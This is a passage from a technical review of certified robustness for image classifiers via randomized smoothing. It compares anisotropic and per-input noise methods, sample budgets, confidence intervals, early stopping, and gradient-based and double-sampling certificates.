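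The comparison counts ties in ANCER's favor, and these may include images that no method certifies. Eiras and colleagues describe ANCER's certificates as "generally superior" to the isotropic ones. That is fair for ImageNet, but with MACER training it holds for only half of the CIFAR-10 images. To ensure that the certified region for a particular image contains the isotropic ball, one can compute both certificates and keep the ellipsoid only when its inscribed radius is at least r_iso and the labels agree. The allowed sampling error for that image must then cover both certificates.

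### Ellipsoids with rotated axes

The axes of ANCER's ellipsoids lie along individual pixels. *RANCER* (Rumezhak, Eiras and colleagues, 2023) removes this restriction. For each image, it computes the Hessian of the loss, a matrix that describes how the loss curves around the image, and uses its eigenvectors as the axes. It then searches for a noise level along each axis. The paper's CIFAR-10 results use one of ANCER's network types and include both measures.

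| Method | Average inscribed radius | Average proxy radius |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Per-input σ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| ANCER | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| RANCER | 0.53 | 0.80 |

RANCER improves on ANCER by 0.079 in proxy radius and retains most of that gain, 0.067, in inscribed radius, the stricter measure. At radius 0.5, certified accuracy rises from 43% to 48%. The written formula for the region omits the rotation, but this affects neither measure, because rotating an ellipsoid doesn't change the length of its shortest axis or its volume.

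RANCER also differs from ANCER in its search. It maximizes only the proxy radius and may lower the noise somewhat below its starting level, which ANCER forbids. Without a run that uses RANCER's search on unrotated axes, we cannot attribute the 0.067 to rotation alone. Rotation also makes the memory much larger, because the system has to store a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix for every certified image.

The per-input σ brought no gain in this experiment and certified far fewer images than the fixed σ at radius 0.25 (38% against 56%). In ANCER's own experiments, it improved every average. The gain from a per-input σ therefore depends heavily on the network and on how well the search for σ works.

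### What lies behind UCAN's 182.6%

UCAN's abstract reports an improvement of up to 182.6% in certified accuracy. This is the relative gain on CIFAR-10 at radius 2.25, where UCAN certifies 65% of images and the best earlier method in the comparison certifies 23%, a difference of 42 percentage points. That earlier method, by Wang, Zhai and colleagues, chooses one noise level per input. Hong and colleagues use the inscribed radius here, so the reported gain does not depend on the volume of the certified region.

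The corresponding headline improvement for ImageNet, 121.1%, does depend on volume. It compares UCAN's proxy radius with the radius of ordinary balls at 3.5, where UCAN certifies 42% of images and the baseline 19%. By inscribed radius, UCAN certifies 38%, an improvement of 100% over the baseline. At radii up to 1.5, UCAN's inscribed balls certify fewer ImageNet images than ANCER's do, for example 53% against 58% at 1.5.

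Both headline results use noise that UCAN generates for each input, so they describe a system that receives its noise parameters from a trusted sender. These parameters appear to carry much of the information about the label. With N = 100,000, an inscribed radius of 2.25 requires noise of at least 0.59 on every pixel. With the best fixed σ, the off-the-shelf classifier of Sun and colleagues certified 4.9% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 2.0, while UCAN certifies 68%. Adding more noise to some pixels cannot restore information that noise of 0.59 has already destroyed, so unequal noise alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

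The mean shift is the most plausible source of the gain. Hong and Hong designed it to move an image near a decision boundary toward the center of its class. When they combined it with per-pixel noise levels, the radius at which 20% of CIFAR-10 images are certified rose from 1.10 to 2.96. In UCAN, Hong and colleagues observed large shifts that compensate for the strong noise. The generator's stated limit on the shift is 1.0 per pixel, which is the whole range from black to white if pixel values run from 0 to 1. They do not report results without the shift, so we cannot tell how much the unequal noise levels contribute.

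Comparing the two measures does not help to split the gain either. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2.25, UCAN's certified accuracy is 65% by inscribed radius but 57% by proxy radius. The proxy radius is always at least as large as the inscribed radius, so a single system could not have lower accuracy by proxy radius. The two figures presumably come from different generators, one trained for each measure.

For CIFAR-10, the baseline row labeled ANCER matches ANCER's results on MACER-trained networks, which are the weakest of its three sets of results at radii 0.5 and 1.0. However, the stated improvements at those radii use ANCER's stronger results of 77% and 53%. The RANCER row comes from a network on which even a fixed σ certified only 1% of images at radius 0.5, so RANCER's low scores at large radii are weak evidence of how well the method works.

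UCAN's ℓ∞ results with Gaussian noise restate its ℓ2 results, because the ℓ∞ radius is the ℓ2 radius divided by √3072. Certifying 73% of images at an ℓ∞ radius of 6/255 is therefore the same as certifying them at an ℓ2 radius of 1.30, which the main comparison already covers. The ℓ1 results with Laplace noise are separate evidence. They also favor UCAN, with 61% certified at radius 2.0 against 48% for the best baseline, but they again use noise computed from each clean image.

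### The same unequal noise for every input

Hong and colleagues compare UCAN's other two options (fixed patterns and noise learned per dataset) with equal noise at σ = 1.0 and report the results as curves.

The fixed patterns had an average noise level of about 1.0. When certificate size was measured by inscribed radius, they improved certified accuracy slightly at best and reduced it on CIFAR-10. When it was measured by proxy radius, they achieved a better balance between accuracy and size.

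The inscribed radius is harder to improve than the proxy radius. Suppose, for example, that equal noise at σ = 1.0 gives p_A = 0.84, and so a radius of 1.0. If half the pixels instead have σ = 0.5 and half have σ = 1.5, p_A has to rise to about 0.88 for the proxy radius to reach 1.0, because that radius uses the geometric mean of the noise levels, 0.87. It has to rise to 0.977 for the inscribed radius to reach 1.0, because that radius uses the smallest level, 0.5.

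Noise learned once for a whole dataset did better. Hong and colleagues report a modest improvement in inscribed radius and a large one in proxy radius, which reached 6 on MNIST. MNIST digits sit in the middle of a mostly black frame, so a network can probably tolerate very strong noise near the edges. On ImageNet, objects appear in many places, so the generator had no consistent area to protect, and the gain in volume was moderate.

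Even the modest improvement in inscribed radius is not evidence that unequal noise is better than equal noise, because Hong and colleagues tuned the range of the learned noise for each dataset and trained the classifier together with it, but kept the baseline at σ = 1.0. Since each inscribed ball is also a standard certificate at the smallest noise level, a fair test would also tune the equal noise level and put the same effort into training its classifier.

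Eiras and colleagues also tried a single noise shape, which they made by averaging ANCER's per-input noise over the images for the CIFAR-10 network trained at σ = 1.0. It did worse than equal noise on both measures, with an average inscribed radius of 0.329 and an average proxy radius of 0.379, against 0.565 for the fixed σ. They take this as support for their view that unequal noise has to depend on the input. This is weak evidence, because an average of many individually chosen shapes need not be a good common shape. Accuracy at radius 0 also fell from 45% to 29%, as one would expect if the averaged noise was too large for the network. A shape optimized for the whole dataset, as in UCAN, is a better test of the idea, and its clear gains are in volume.

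## How much of a gain can come from the number of samples?

A larger certification budget N raises certified radii even when the classifier, the noise and the shape of the region stay the same. Published budgets range from about 2,000 to 100,000 noisy copies per image, so part of a reported gain may come from N alone. The amount N can contribute depends mostly on how close p_A is to 1.

### The ceiling

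Suppose all N copies receive the same label. If the label's true probability is p, this happens with probability p^N. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound is the p for which that probability equals α, so it is α^(1/N), and the certified radius is

σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).

No classifier, however robust, can get a larger radius from the standard procedure with this σ, N and α. The table gives this maximum for α = 0.001 as a multiple of σ. The other two columns give the radius when the observed share of votes is 0.99 or 0.8.

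| N | All copies agree | Share 0.99 | Share 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.46 | 1.98 | 0.70 |
| 10,000 | 3.20 | 2.21 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 3.81 | 2.29 | 0.83 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35 | 2.31 | 0.84 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 2.33 | 0.84 |

Going from 10,000 to 1,000,000 copies raises the radius by 5% for an image with p_A = 0.8, and by 36% for an image on which all copies agree. The radius when all copies agree is the ceiling for a given number of copies, and doubling its value at N = 10,000 would take about 90 billion copies. Relaxing α from 0.001 to 0.01 raises the ceiling only as much as drawing 1.5 times as many copies.

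The ceiling matters most in tables of certified accuracy at fixed radii, where a zero may reflect the number of samples rather than the classifier. With σ = 0.5, the ceiling is 1.60 for N = 10,000 and 1.91 for N = 100,000. The σ = 0.5 classifier of Sun and colleagues, tested with N = 10,000, therefore certified nothing at radius 1.75, which requires about 30,000 agreeing copies. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) used N = 100,000 with the same σ, and its single networks certified between 6.6% and 23.4% of CIFAR-10 images at that radius, depending on the training method.

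### What fewer copies cost

Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, certified the networks of Cohen and colleagues using 25 or more copies. On CIFAR-10, reducing the number of copies from 10,000 to 1,000 lowered the average radius by 13% to 19%, depending on σ. Reducing it from 10,000 to 100 lowered the average radius by 45% to 49%.

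They report in their abstract that cutting the number of samples by one or two orders of magnitude commonly shrinks the radius by about 20%. A cut of two orders of magnitude has this effect only if it starts from 100,000 samples. They found little difference between 100,000 and 10,000 samples, so going from 100,000 to 1,000 shrinks the radius by roughly a fifth, while going from 10,000 to 100 shrinks it by about half.

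On ImageNet, going from the largest budget in the table to 1,000 copies reduced the average radius by 18% to 30%. The table gives that largest budget as 10,000, but the text gives it as 100,000. The text is probably right, because a tenfold cut can hardly cause an average loss of 30%. Even an image on which all copies agree loses only 23% of its radius between N = 10,000 and N = 1,000. Only images with p_A below about 0.65 lose more, and their radii are too small to affect the average much.

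Seferis and colleagues also derive a rule of thumb. If most images have p_A above 0.8, a budget of N gives about

1 − 1.64z/√N

of the average radius that unlimited sampling would give, where z = Φ⁻¹(1 − α), or 3.09 for α = 0.001. The predicted loss is 51% for N = 100, 16% for 1,000, 5% for 10,000 and 1.6% for 100,000. The derivation assumes that p_A stays some distance below 1, so the rule misses the ceiling. On a test set with many images close to the ceiling, a larger N adds more than the rule predicts, which can be enough to change the ranking of two methods with similar averages.

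For images further from the ceiling, using the same computation to improve the classifier often helps more than drawing more samples. Horváth and colleagues average the outputs of several networks that differ only in their random starting point. The same noise affects each network differently, so the average fluctuates less and gives the correct label on more of the noisy copies. This raises p_A itself, whereas more copies only improve the estimate of p_A.

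In a model of the effect for one CIFAR-10 image, increasing the number of noisy copies from 1,000 to 50,000 raised a single network's expected certified radius by 28%. Using 50 networks on the original 1,000 copies, which takes the same number of forward passes, raised it by 191%. On the test set, a single network was also compared with an ensemble at equal numbers of passes. The extra copies brought the single network only marginal gains at most radii, and it outperformed the ensemble only at radii too large for the ensemble to certify.

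### Tighter intervals

A better confidence interval can also raise the radius without more copies. The Clopper–Pearson interval is the shortest valid one that depends only on the vote count, but it is still cautious. With N copies there are only N + 1 possible counts, so its actual error probability is usually below α. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, removes this slack with a random number W, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If x copies receive the top label, the new lower bound is the smallest p for which

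P(more than x votes) + W × P(exactly x votes) > α.

Setting W = 1 gives the ordinary bound, while a random W makes the error probability exactly α for every p. Voráček proves that no other valid interval excludes wrong values more often, so no further improvement can come from this source.

The gain is small. When all copies agree, the bound becomes (α/W)^(1/N). For N = 100,000 and W = 0.5, that raises the radius from 3.81σ to 3.84σ. Certified accuracy no longer drops straight to zero at 3.81σ, because about 37% of the images with full agreement reach 3.85σ and about 2% reach 4σ. Away from the 3.81σ ceiling, the change is smaller than the effect of one more vote.

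Because the rule uses a random number W, two runs with identical votes can give different radii, so the user must draw W once and keep it. If all copies of an image agree and W falls below α, the rule excludes every p below 1 and the radius is infinite. This happens for one in 1,000 images whose copies all agree, and it is part of the permitted error.

Using the runner-up's probability p_B makes a bigger difference. If p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.2, the simple formula certifies nothing, because p_A is below one half, while the two-probability formula gives a radius of 0.36σ. For a CIFAR-10 network with σ = 1.0, Voráček found an average radius of 0.50 with the simple formula and 0.61 with the two-probability formula. A method that uses the two-probability formula can therefore appear 22% better than a baseline that uses the simple one, even if nothing else differs.

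The second formula needs a lower bound on p_A and an upper bound on p_B, and researchers disagree about how to divide α between them. Voráček gives one part to each bound. Delattre and colleagues argue that splitting α in half is invalid because the intervals for different classes depend on one another. They group unlikely classes together, which works because a group's total probability is an upper limit for each member's probability. If the group gets more votes than the runner-up in a first batch of copies, their method removes classes from the group and bounds them separately.

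Splitting α into halves is valid if the top class has already been chosen from a separate first batch. The true runner-up is then a fixed but unknown class, and an upper bound computed from its votes fails with probability at most α/2. The class with the most votes among the others has at least as many as the true runner-up, so its upper bound is at least as high. The argument fails if the same copies are also used to choose the top class, because any class might then lead by luck.

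How α is split matters little unless the split is extreme. With N = 10,000, the ceiling on the certified radius is 3.20σ if all of α goes to the bound on p_A, 3.17σ with a two-way split and 3.15σ with a four-way split. Splitting α over all 1,000 ImageNet classes lowers it to 2.99σ.

### Stopping early

Checking whether an image is certified at one chosen radius often takes only a few copies. Horváth and colleagues sample in stages of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 fresh copies. After each stage, the procedure certifies the radius if the lower bound on p_A is high enough and abstains if an upper bound shows that success is unlikely. Otherwise it moves to the next stage. Any of the four stages could produce a false certificate, so each is limited to an error probability of α/4. To make up for this stricter limit, the last stage uses 120,000 copies instead of 100,000, which keeps the maximum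 certifiable radius at 3.81σ.

For a CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.25 and a target radius of 0.25, the first stage settled 75% of the images and only 3% reached the last stage. The average number of copies was 20 times lower than with a fixed N of 100,000. For a target radius of 0.75, it was only six times lower. That radius requires a p_A of at least 99.87%, and about 6,100 copies would all have to agree to show this with an error probability of α/4. The first two stages use fewer copies than that, so they can reject an image but cannot certify one.

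According to Voráček, a 2022 method by Chen and colleagues chooses N separately for each image. It estimates p_A roughly from a small sample, then picks an N that should keep the loss in radius within a set amount. The choice of N is heuristic, so the loss may exceed that amount.

Voráček's confidence sequences can solve both problems with a guarantee. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every copy, and with probability at least 1 − α all of these intervals contain p_A. The user can therefore check the result after each copy and stop at any time.

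One of his two constructions uses an imaginary gambler for each candidate value p. The gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets on whether each new copy will receive the top label, at odds that would be fair if p were the true probability. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake in a fair game ever reaches 1/α is at most α, so p can be ruled out once the stake gets that high. After H votes for the top label among t copies, the gambler bets a share (H + ½)/(t + 1) of the stake on the top label and the rest against it. These bets are the same for every p, so one sequence of copies tests all candidates at once.

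The other construction computes an ordinary interval each time the sample has grown by a fixed factor. The kth interval is allowed a failure probability of α/(k(k + 1)), and these probabilities add up to α. The early intervals therefore get most of α, whereas the staged method of Horváth and colleagues divides it evenly.

Voráček compared the betting sequence with staged sampling on two CIFAR-10 networks with σ = 1.0. The table shows the average number of copies needed to decide whether an image is certified.

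| Network and target radius | Staged sampling | Betting sequence |
|---|---|---|
| First network, 0.5 | 1,976 | 531 |
| First network, 2.0 | 4,623 | 2,130 |
| Retrained network, 0.5 | 4,150 | 2,206 |
| Retrained network, 2.0 | 4,760 | 3,932 |

The savings depend heavily on the network, even though the second network was only a retrained version of the first. Time also fell by a smaller factor than the number of copies. For the first network at radius 0.5, the time per image fell from 0.13 to 0.05 seconds, a factor of 2.6, while the number of copies fell by a factor of 3.7.

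For the task of Chen and colleagues, Voráček ran each method until the interval for p_A was narrower than 0.01. This took about 200,000 copies with either confidence sequence and 769,000 with staged sampling.

Early stopping reduces the computation needed for certification but does not enlarge any radius. A run that stops once it has certified radius 0.5 does not show whether the image would also pass at 0.75, so its results cannot be used to compute an average certified radius.

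### Comparing methods at equal cost

A fair comparison gives each method the same total cost per image and lets it spend that total as it likes. This requires four things:

- The count includes every forward and backward pass for an image. That covers the first batch, any search for the noise, any auxiliary network, and any sampling for gradients or from a second noise distribution.
- The total α is the same, however many certificates share it.
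- The baseline gets the same total, the same confidence interval and the same stopping rule as the new method.
- Both methods run on the same hardware, and the paper reports the time per image.

The time is necessary because some passes take longer than others. A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass. A small network that runs once per image, like UCAN's noise generators, adds almost no time, whereas a diffusion denoiser runs on every noisy copy and can take longer than the classifier. Time spent on one-off work such as training should be reported separately, because its share per image depends on how many images the system will process.

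ANCER's 100 search steps with 100 noisy copies each add up to 10,000 forward and 10,000 backward passes. That is equivalent to about 30,000 forward passes, on top of the 100,000 for the certificate and the search for a single σ that comes first. On one type of graphics card, the average times per image were:

| Dataset | Fixed σ | Per-input σ | ANCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.6 s | 1.8 s | 2.7 s |
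| ImageNet | 109.5 s | 136.0 s | 147.0 s |

ANCER takes 69% longer than a fixed σ on CIFAR-10 and 34% longer on ImageNet. With 69% more time, the fixed-σ baseline could draw 169,000 noisy copies of each image instead of 100,000. The largest radius it could certify would rise from 3.81σ to 3.94σ, and the certified radius of an image with p_A = 0.8 would grow by less than 1%. ANCER's gains in average inscribed radius on CIFAR-10 were much larger, so extra sampling cannot explain them. The measured times are a poor guide to long-term use, however, because ANCER slows down as its memory grows.

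Sun and colleagues report that inference takes about 60% longer with dual smoothing than with standard smoothing. In that time, standard smoothing with a fixed noise level could draw 16,000 copies instead of 10,000. With σ = 0.5, the ceiling on the certified radius would rise from 1.60 to 1.67, still short of 1.75, and the radius for an image with p_A = 0.8 would grow by about 1%. Allowing equal inference time therefore improves the fixed-noise results slightly but changes the comparison little.

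The variance estimator needs to be trained only once. With three candidate levels and 100 copies per level, labeling the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images for it takes 15 million forward passes, as many as certifying 1,500 images with N = 10,000.

The number of samples that multi-scale smoothing uses depends on how many noise levels each image needs. In Jeong and Shin's CIFAR-10 results without finetuning, about 44% of images had no majority at σ = 1.0 and went on to σ = 0.5, and some of those went on to σ = 0.25. If each level uses N samples, the average per image is between 1.4N and 1.9N. The overhead of dual smoothing falls within this range.

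### Guarantees that hold on average

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, from November 2026, reduces the computation much further by weakening the guarantee. Its method replaces the certificate with a test called a proxy, which adds noise to the image once and accepts the prediction if the base classifier's score for the predicted label exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the method runs the full certificate on a few hundred unlabeled images and chooses the lowest threshold at which the proxy rarely accepts an image that the full certificate rejects.

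The limit on wrong approvals must also hold for attacked images. With Gaussian noise, the standard bound caps how far an attacker can raise the probability of approval. To allow 5% wrong approvals under attack, the method therefore calibrates on clean images to the stricter level Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ). For σ = 0.5, this level is 1.6% at radius 0.25 and 0.4% at radius 0.5.

On ImageNet at radius 0.14, with σ = 0.5, the proxy approved 56.1% of predictions, while the standard certificate with 2,000 forward passes certified 70.1%. The paper reports a 1,950-fold reduction in forward passes for the certification step alone. But the system still uses 50 noisy copies to choose the label, so it needs 51 passes in total, a 39-fold reduction.

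The proxy can also run first, with the full certificate run only on the images that the proxy rejects. This approves 72.4% of images, 2.3 points more than the full certificate alone. This difference is the share of images that the proxy approves but the full certificate does not. This version is only 2.4 times as fast as the standard procedure at radius 0.14, and 1.3 times as fast at radius 0.5.

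The standard certificate's α limits the probability of error for each image separately, whereas the proxy's 5% is an average over images, calibration sets and noise. The proxy may therefore wrongly accept a changed prediction almost every time for a particular image, as long as such images are rare enough.

The errors are unevenly distributed. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12, the full certificate did not support about 6% of all approvals, but the share was about 12% for cats and deer and 10% to 11% for images that scored just above the threshold. The guarantee assumes that clean images come from the same distribution as the calibration images, so it would no longer apply if an attacker could choose which clean images to submit and concentrated on such cases.

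A deployed system also has only one calibration set, and its error rate may exceed the average. In CIFAR-10 experiments with a limit of 5% at radius zero, the error rate averaged 5.0% over many calibration sets of 500 images, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points. With 5,000 images, the standard deviation was 0.45 points.

To compare the two approaches directly, we can give the standard procedure the same 5% allowance, since an error of at most 5% for every image is also at most 5% on average. At radius 0.14 with σ = 0.5, an image needs p_A above 0.61. With α = 0.05, 37 votes for the top label from 50 fresh copies are enough to establish this. From the certified shares published for larger radii, we estimate that about 62% of the ImageNet images would pass, compared with 56% for the proxy. The standard procedure would take 100 passes, including 50 to choose the label, while the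 proxy takes 51.

At radius 0.5, an image would need 47 of the 50 votes, and about 45% of images would pass, compared with 29% for the proxy. Even with the usual α of 0.001, 42 votes would be enough at radius 0.14, and about 55% of images would pass. Small radii need few copies, so by this estimate standard certificates could also make much of the saving, and the guarantee would still hold for each image.

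## Do certificates that use more than the top-class probability beat the standard bound?

No certificate based on σ and p_A alone can exceed the standard Gaussian bound, because the base classifier might have a flat decision boundary, for which that bound is exact. If a further measurement rules out this case, the certificate only has to cover the worst classifier that fits both p_A and the new measurement, so the certified radius can grow without changing the classifier or the noise.

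### Telling a classifier apart from the flat cut

In Cohen and colleagues' number-line example, the base classifier returns "no" only in an interval around zero. With σ = 1, the standard radius at zero is 0.1, although the true radius is infinite. A linear classifier with the same p_A would have its boundary 0.1 away from zero.

Two kinds of measurement can tell these classifiers apart. One is the gradient, the rate at which the probability of "yes" changes as the input moves. At this point, it is 0.40 per unit of distance for the flat cut and zero, by symmetry, for the real classifier. The other is the share of "yes" votes under different noise. With σ = 0.5, the flat cut would return "yes" on 58% of noisy copies and the real classifier on 22%. Both measurements need only the labels of noisy copies, so they work for any base classifier.

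### Certificates that use the gradient

*Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) and *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) independently derived the same ℓ2 certificate. It uses the top label's probability at x, p_A, and the length of that probability's gradient at x, G.

For the flat cut, G equals φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A))/σ, where φ is the standard normal density. This is the largest value possible for a given p_A. If the measured G is smaller, the worst remaining classifier gives the top label inside a slab between two parallel boundaries and another label on both sides. Let the boundaries lie at distances σw₁ and σw₂ from x, with w₂ negative because it is on the far side. The certified radius is R = σr, where r, w₁ and w₂ solve

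Φ(w₁) − Φ(w₂) = p_A,

φ(w₁) − φ(w₂) = σG,

Φ(w₁ − r) − Φ(w₂ − r) = 1/2.

The first two equations make the slab match the measured probability and gradient. The third gives the shift at which the top label's probability falls to one half. Mohapatra and colleagues print the second equation with the opposite sign, which would give wrong radii. The table shows the solution for σ = 1.

| p_A | Standard radius | G at half the flat cut's value | G = 0 |
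|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 | 1.27 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 1.43 | 1.64 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 2.43 | 2.58 |

The last column shows the maximum gain from knowing the gradient. This gain is large when p_A is close to one half, but only 11% at p_A = 0.99. In the number-line example, knowing that the gradient is zero raises the certified radius from 0.10 to 0.43, but the radius remains finite.

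The gain is limited because the gradient can be zero even when the other labels lie in just two regions on opposite sides of the input. An attacker only has to reach one of them. That region can hold half of the other labels' total probability, so the radius is close to the standard radius for a classifier with half as many errors. Since the bound is tight, no proof can give a larger radius from p_A and G alone. Levine and colleagues therefore call the modest gain a "meaningful negative result".

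### What does estimating the gradient cost?

The base classifier returns only labels, so backpropagation cannot compute the gradient. One can instead estimate it by averaging the noise vectors of the copies that receive the top label and dividing by σ². In 3,072 dimensions this average is very noisy. Mohapatra and colleagues put the number of samples needed for a useful estimate of the whole gradient at 10 billion for CIFAR-10 and nearly a trillion for ImageNet.

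The ℓ2 certificate requires only the gradient's length, G, which is easier to estimate. A longer gradient gives a smaller radius, so a valid certificate requires an upper bound on G. Levine and colleagues take the dot product of the noise vectors from two independent noisy copies of the image, and replace it with zero unless both copies receive the top label. The average over many pairs estimates σ⁴G². The number of copies needed grows in proportion to the dimension. By their formula, a CIFAR-10 image with p_A = 0.8 and a true gradient of zero would need about 120 million copies before the upper bound fell below the value of G for a flat cut.

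Their experiments support this. On MNIST digits reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, which have only 49 coordinates, the certificates did not grow significantly until N reached 10 million.

Mohapatra and colleagues found a better estimator, for which the number of noisy copies needed grows only with the square root of the dimension. They used 200,000 copies per image on CIFAR-10 and 1.25 million on ImageNet, and the same numbers for the standard bound. They computed both certificates on the networks of Cohen and colleagues, so differences between the results come from the certificates and not the networks. The ℓ2 gains were still marginal.

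The main reason is more likely to be that most images have either a gradient close to the flat cut's or a p_A so high that the gradient can add little. Sampling error is probably a smaller factor. A rough calculation from their formulas suggests that, for a CIFAR-10 image with a true gradient of zero, 200,000 copies can bring the upper bound on σG down to about 0.04, well below the flat cut's value of 0.28 at p_A = 0.8.

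Levine and colleagues also tried a measurement for which the number of samples needed does not depend on the dimension. Their "dipole smoothing" classifies both each noisy copy x + ε and its opposite x − ε, and counts how often both receive the top label. If errors often occur at opposite points, no single direction leads toward all of them, so the certified radius is larger.

The effect is small unless errors at opposite points coincide much more often than they would by chance. With σ = 1 and independent errors, the radius rises from 1.28 to 1.31 for p_A = 0.9 and from 0.25 to 0.31 for p_A = 0.6, ignoring sampling error. The method also has only half as many independent copies and has to bound two probabilities. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it brought modest gains, mostly for images with small radii and mainly at N = 1,000,000. Large radii often shrank, typically by less than 1%.

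### Why the gradient helps more against other attacks

With the gradient included, the certified region is no longer a ball, even though the noise is equal on all coordinates. The region is shortest in the direction where the top label's probability falls fastest and longest in the opposite direction. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget can move in exactly that shortest direction, so the ℓ2 radius is the region's shortest extent.

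Other attackers cannot follow the gradient, which is the worst direction. Under an ℓ1 budget, the attack that limits the certificate puts the whole change into one pixel value. If the gradient is spread evenly over 3,072 coordinates, each component is less than 2% of its length, so this attack moves almost at right angles to the gradient. An attacker who can change only the red channel is restricted in a similar way. Mohapatra and colleagues found significant gains in certified robustness against both attackers. Their ℓ1 results remained below those of smoothing with uniform noise, but uniform noise performs poorly against ℓ2 attacks. They report the best joint performance for a system that has to resist both ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks.

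For ℓ∞ attacks, the certificate requires the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components, and the number of noisy copies needed to estimate that sum again grows in proportion to the dimension. With 4 million copies per CIFAR-10 image, the ℓ∞ gain was small.

Ranking these certificates by the volume of the certified region would be misleading, because it would favor the images for which the ℓ2 radius is no larger than the standard one. When G equals its value for the flat cut, the base classifier must be the flat cut, and the certified region is everything on the near side of its boundary. That region has infinite volume, but its inscribed radius is exactly the standard one. As G falls, the inscribed radius rises and the volume becomes finite.

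### Sampling from a second noise distribution

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measures the top label's probability under two noise distributions, P and Q. The smoothed classifier uses P, and Q only provides more information about the base classifier. Because the certificate still covers the classifier smoothed with P, the method can choose Q separately for each image without the soundness problem of per-input noise.

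Write f(ε) = 1 if the base classifier gives the top label at x + ε, and f(ε) = 0 otherwise. To test a perturbation δ, the method solves the problem

minimize E_P[f(ε + δ)], subject to E_P[f(ε)] = p_A, E_Q[f(ε)] = q_A and 0 ≤ f ≤ 1.

The minimum is the smallest share the top label can have after the perturbation δ, given both measurements. If it exceeds one half, the certificate covers δ. Without the condition on q_A, the same minimization gives the standard bound.

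The worst classifier again follows a simple rule. With p and q as the densities of the two distributions, it gives the top label wherever

p(ε − δ) < λ₁p(ε) + λ₂q(ε),

and the numbers λ₁ and λ₂ make it match p_A and q_A. The method finds them by binary search and repeats the test to find the largest radius. This takes 3 to 11 seconds per image, compared with about 200 seconds of sampling on ImageNet.

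Sampling gives an interval for each probability, so the certificate has to hold for every pair of values in these intervals. Using the lower end of each interval would not be safe, because the radius can increase as q_A moves in either direction from the value implied by the flat cut. The method therefore searches for the pair that gives the smallest radius.

### The noise has to vary in length

Under ordinary Gaussian noise, a second noise level gives almost no useful information in high dimensions. On CIFAR-10, the noisy copies of an image lie in a thin shell at a distance of about 27.7 from it for σ = 0.5 and about 22.2 for σ = 0.4. A classifier can therefore make any predictions in the inner shell and still match, in the outer shell, the linear classifier that is the worst case for the standard bound.

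Li and colleagues therefore use a generalized Gaussian distribution, with density proportional to

‖ε‖^(−2k) exp(−‖ε‖²/(2σ′²)), where σ′ = σ√(d/(d − 2k)).

The choice of σ′ gives the noise the same root-mean-square length as ordinary Gaussian noise with level σ. The length varies widely when k is close to d/2. With k = d/2 − 6, the setting used for CIFAR-10, about 80% of the noise at σ = 0.5 has a length between 20 and 34. At σ = 0.4 the range is 16 to 28, so the two distributions overlap.

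Their main theoretical result also uses this noise. It assumes that a fixed share of ordinary Gaussian noise is shorter than some threshold T, and that the base classifier gives the top label whenever the noise is shorter than T, except on a set of probability zero. Li and colleagues call this the concentration property. Let Q be the generalized noise cut off at length T, so that q_A = 1. They prove that the certified radius is then at least 0.02σ√d for sufficiently large d. For the ImageNet networks, whose cropped input pictures have 150,528 coordinates, this lower bound would be about 7.8σ, whereas the standard procedure cannot exceed 3.81σ with 100,000 copies.

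They tested the property on 89 ImageNet images by adding noise of increasing length in random directions. For most images, the network's label was almost always correct up to some length and almost always wrong beyond it. But the theorem requires no errors at all below that length, and sampling cannot establish this. Even if all N copies from Q agree, we can only conclude that q_A is at least α^(1/N). In their simulations, the small error rate this leaves possible quickly suppressed the growth with √d, although double sampling still certified more than the standard bound under the same noise.

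### Gains under generalized noise

In the main experiments, double sampling draws 50,000 copies from each of the distributions P and Q and allows each interval an error probability of α/2. The standard certificate draws all 100,000 copies from P. Both use the same networks, trained with generalized noise. On ImageNet, Q is the truncated version of P. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, a generalized Gaussian with a noise level 20% lower than P's worked better as Q.

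The table shows certified accuracy in percent for networks trained with only Gaussian augmentation (adding Gaussian noise to the training images). Each entry is the highest over σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0.

| Dataset and certificate | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 96.9 | 88.4 | 57.6 | 25.5 |
| MNIST, double sampling | 97.0 | 89.8 | 61.6 | 34.1 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 41.3 | 18.9 | 10.2 | 4.1 |
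| CIFAR-10, double sampling | 42.7 | 20.6 | 12.5 | 6.4 |
| ImageNet, standard | 47.0 | 33.2 | 21.4 | 13.7 |
| ImageNet, double sampling | 48.4 | 35.3 | 23.3 | 18.7 |

The gain at radius 2.0 is 8.6 percentage points on MNIST and 2.3 on CIFAR-10. That difference mostly reflects how many images have a radius just below 2.0. The ACR gains at σ = 1.0 are similar, at 5.1% on MNIST and 4.9% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet the ACR gain is 10.8%. Across the three training methods that Li and colleagues tried, the ACR gain was about 5% on MNIST, 4% to 5% on CIFAR-10 and 7% to 11% on ImageNet.

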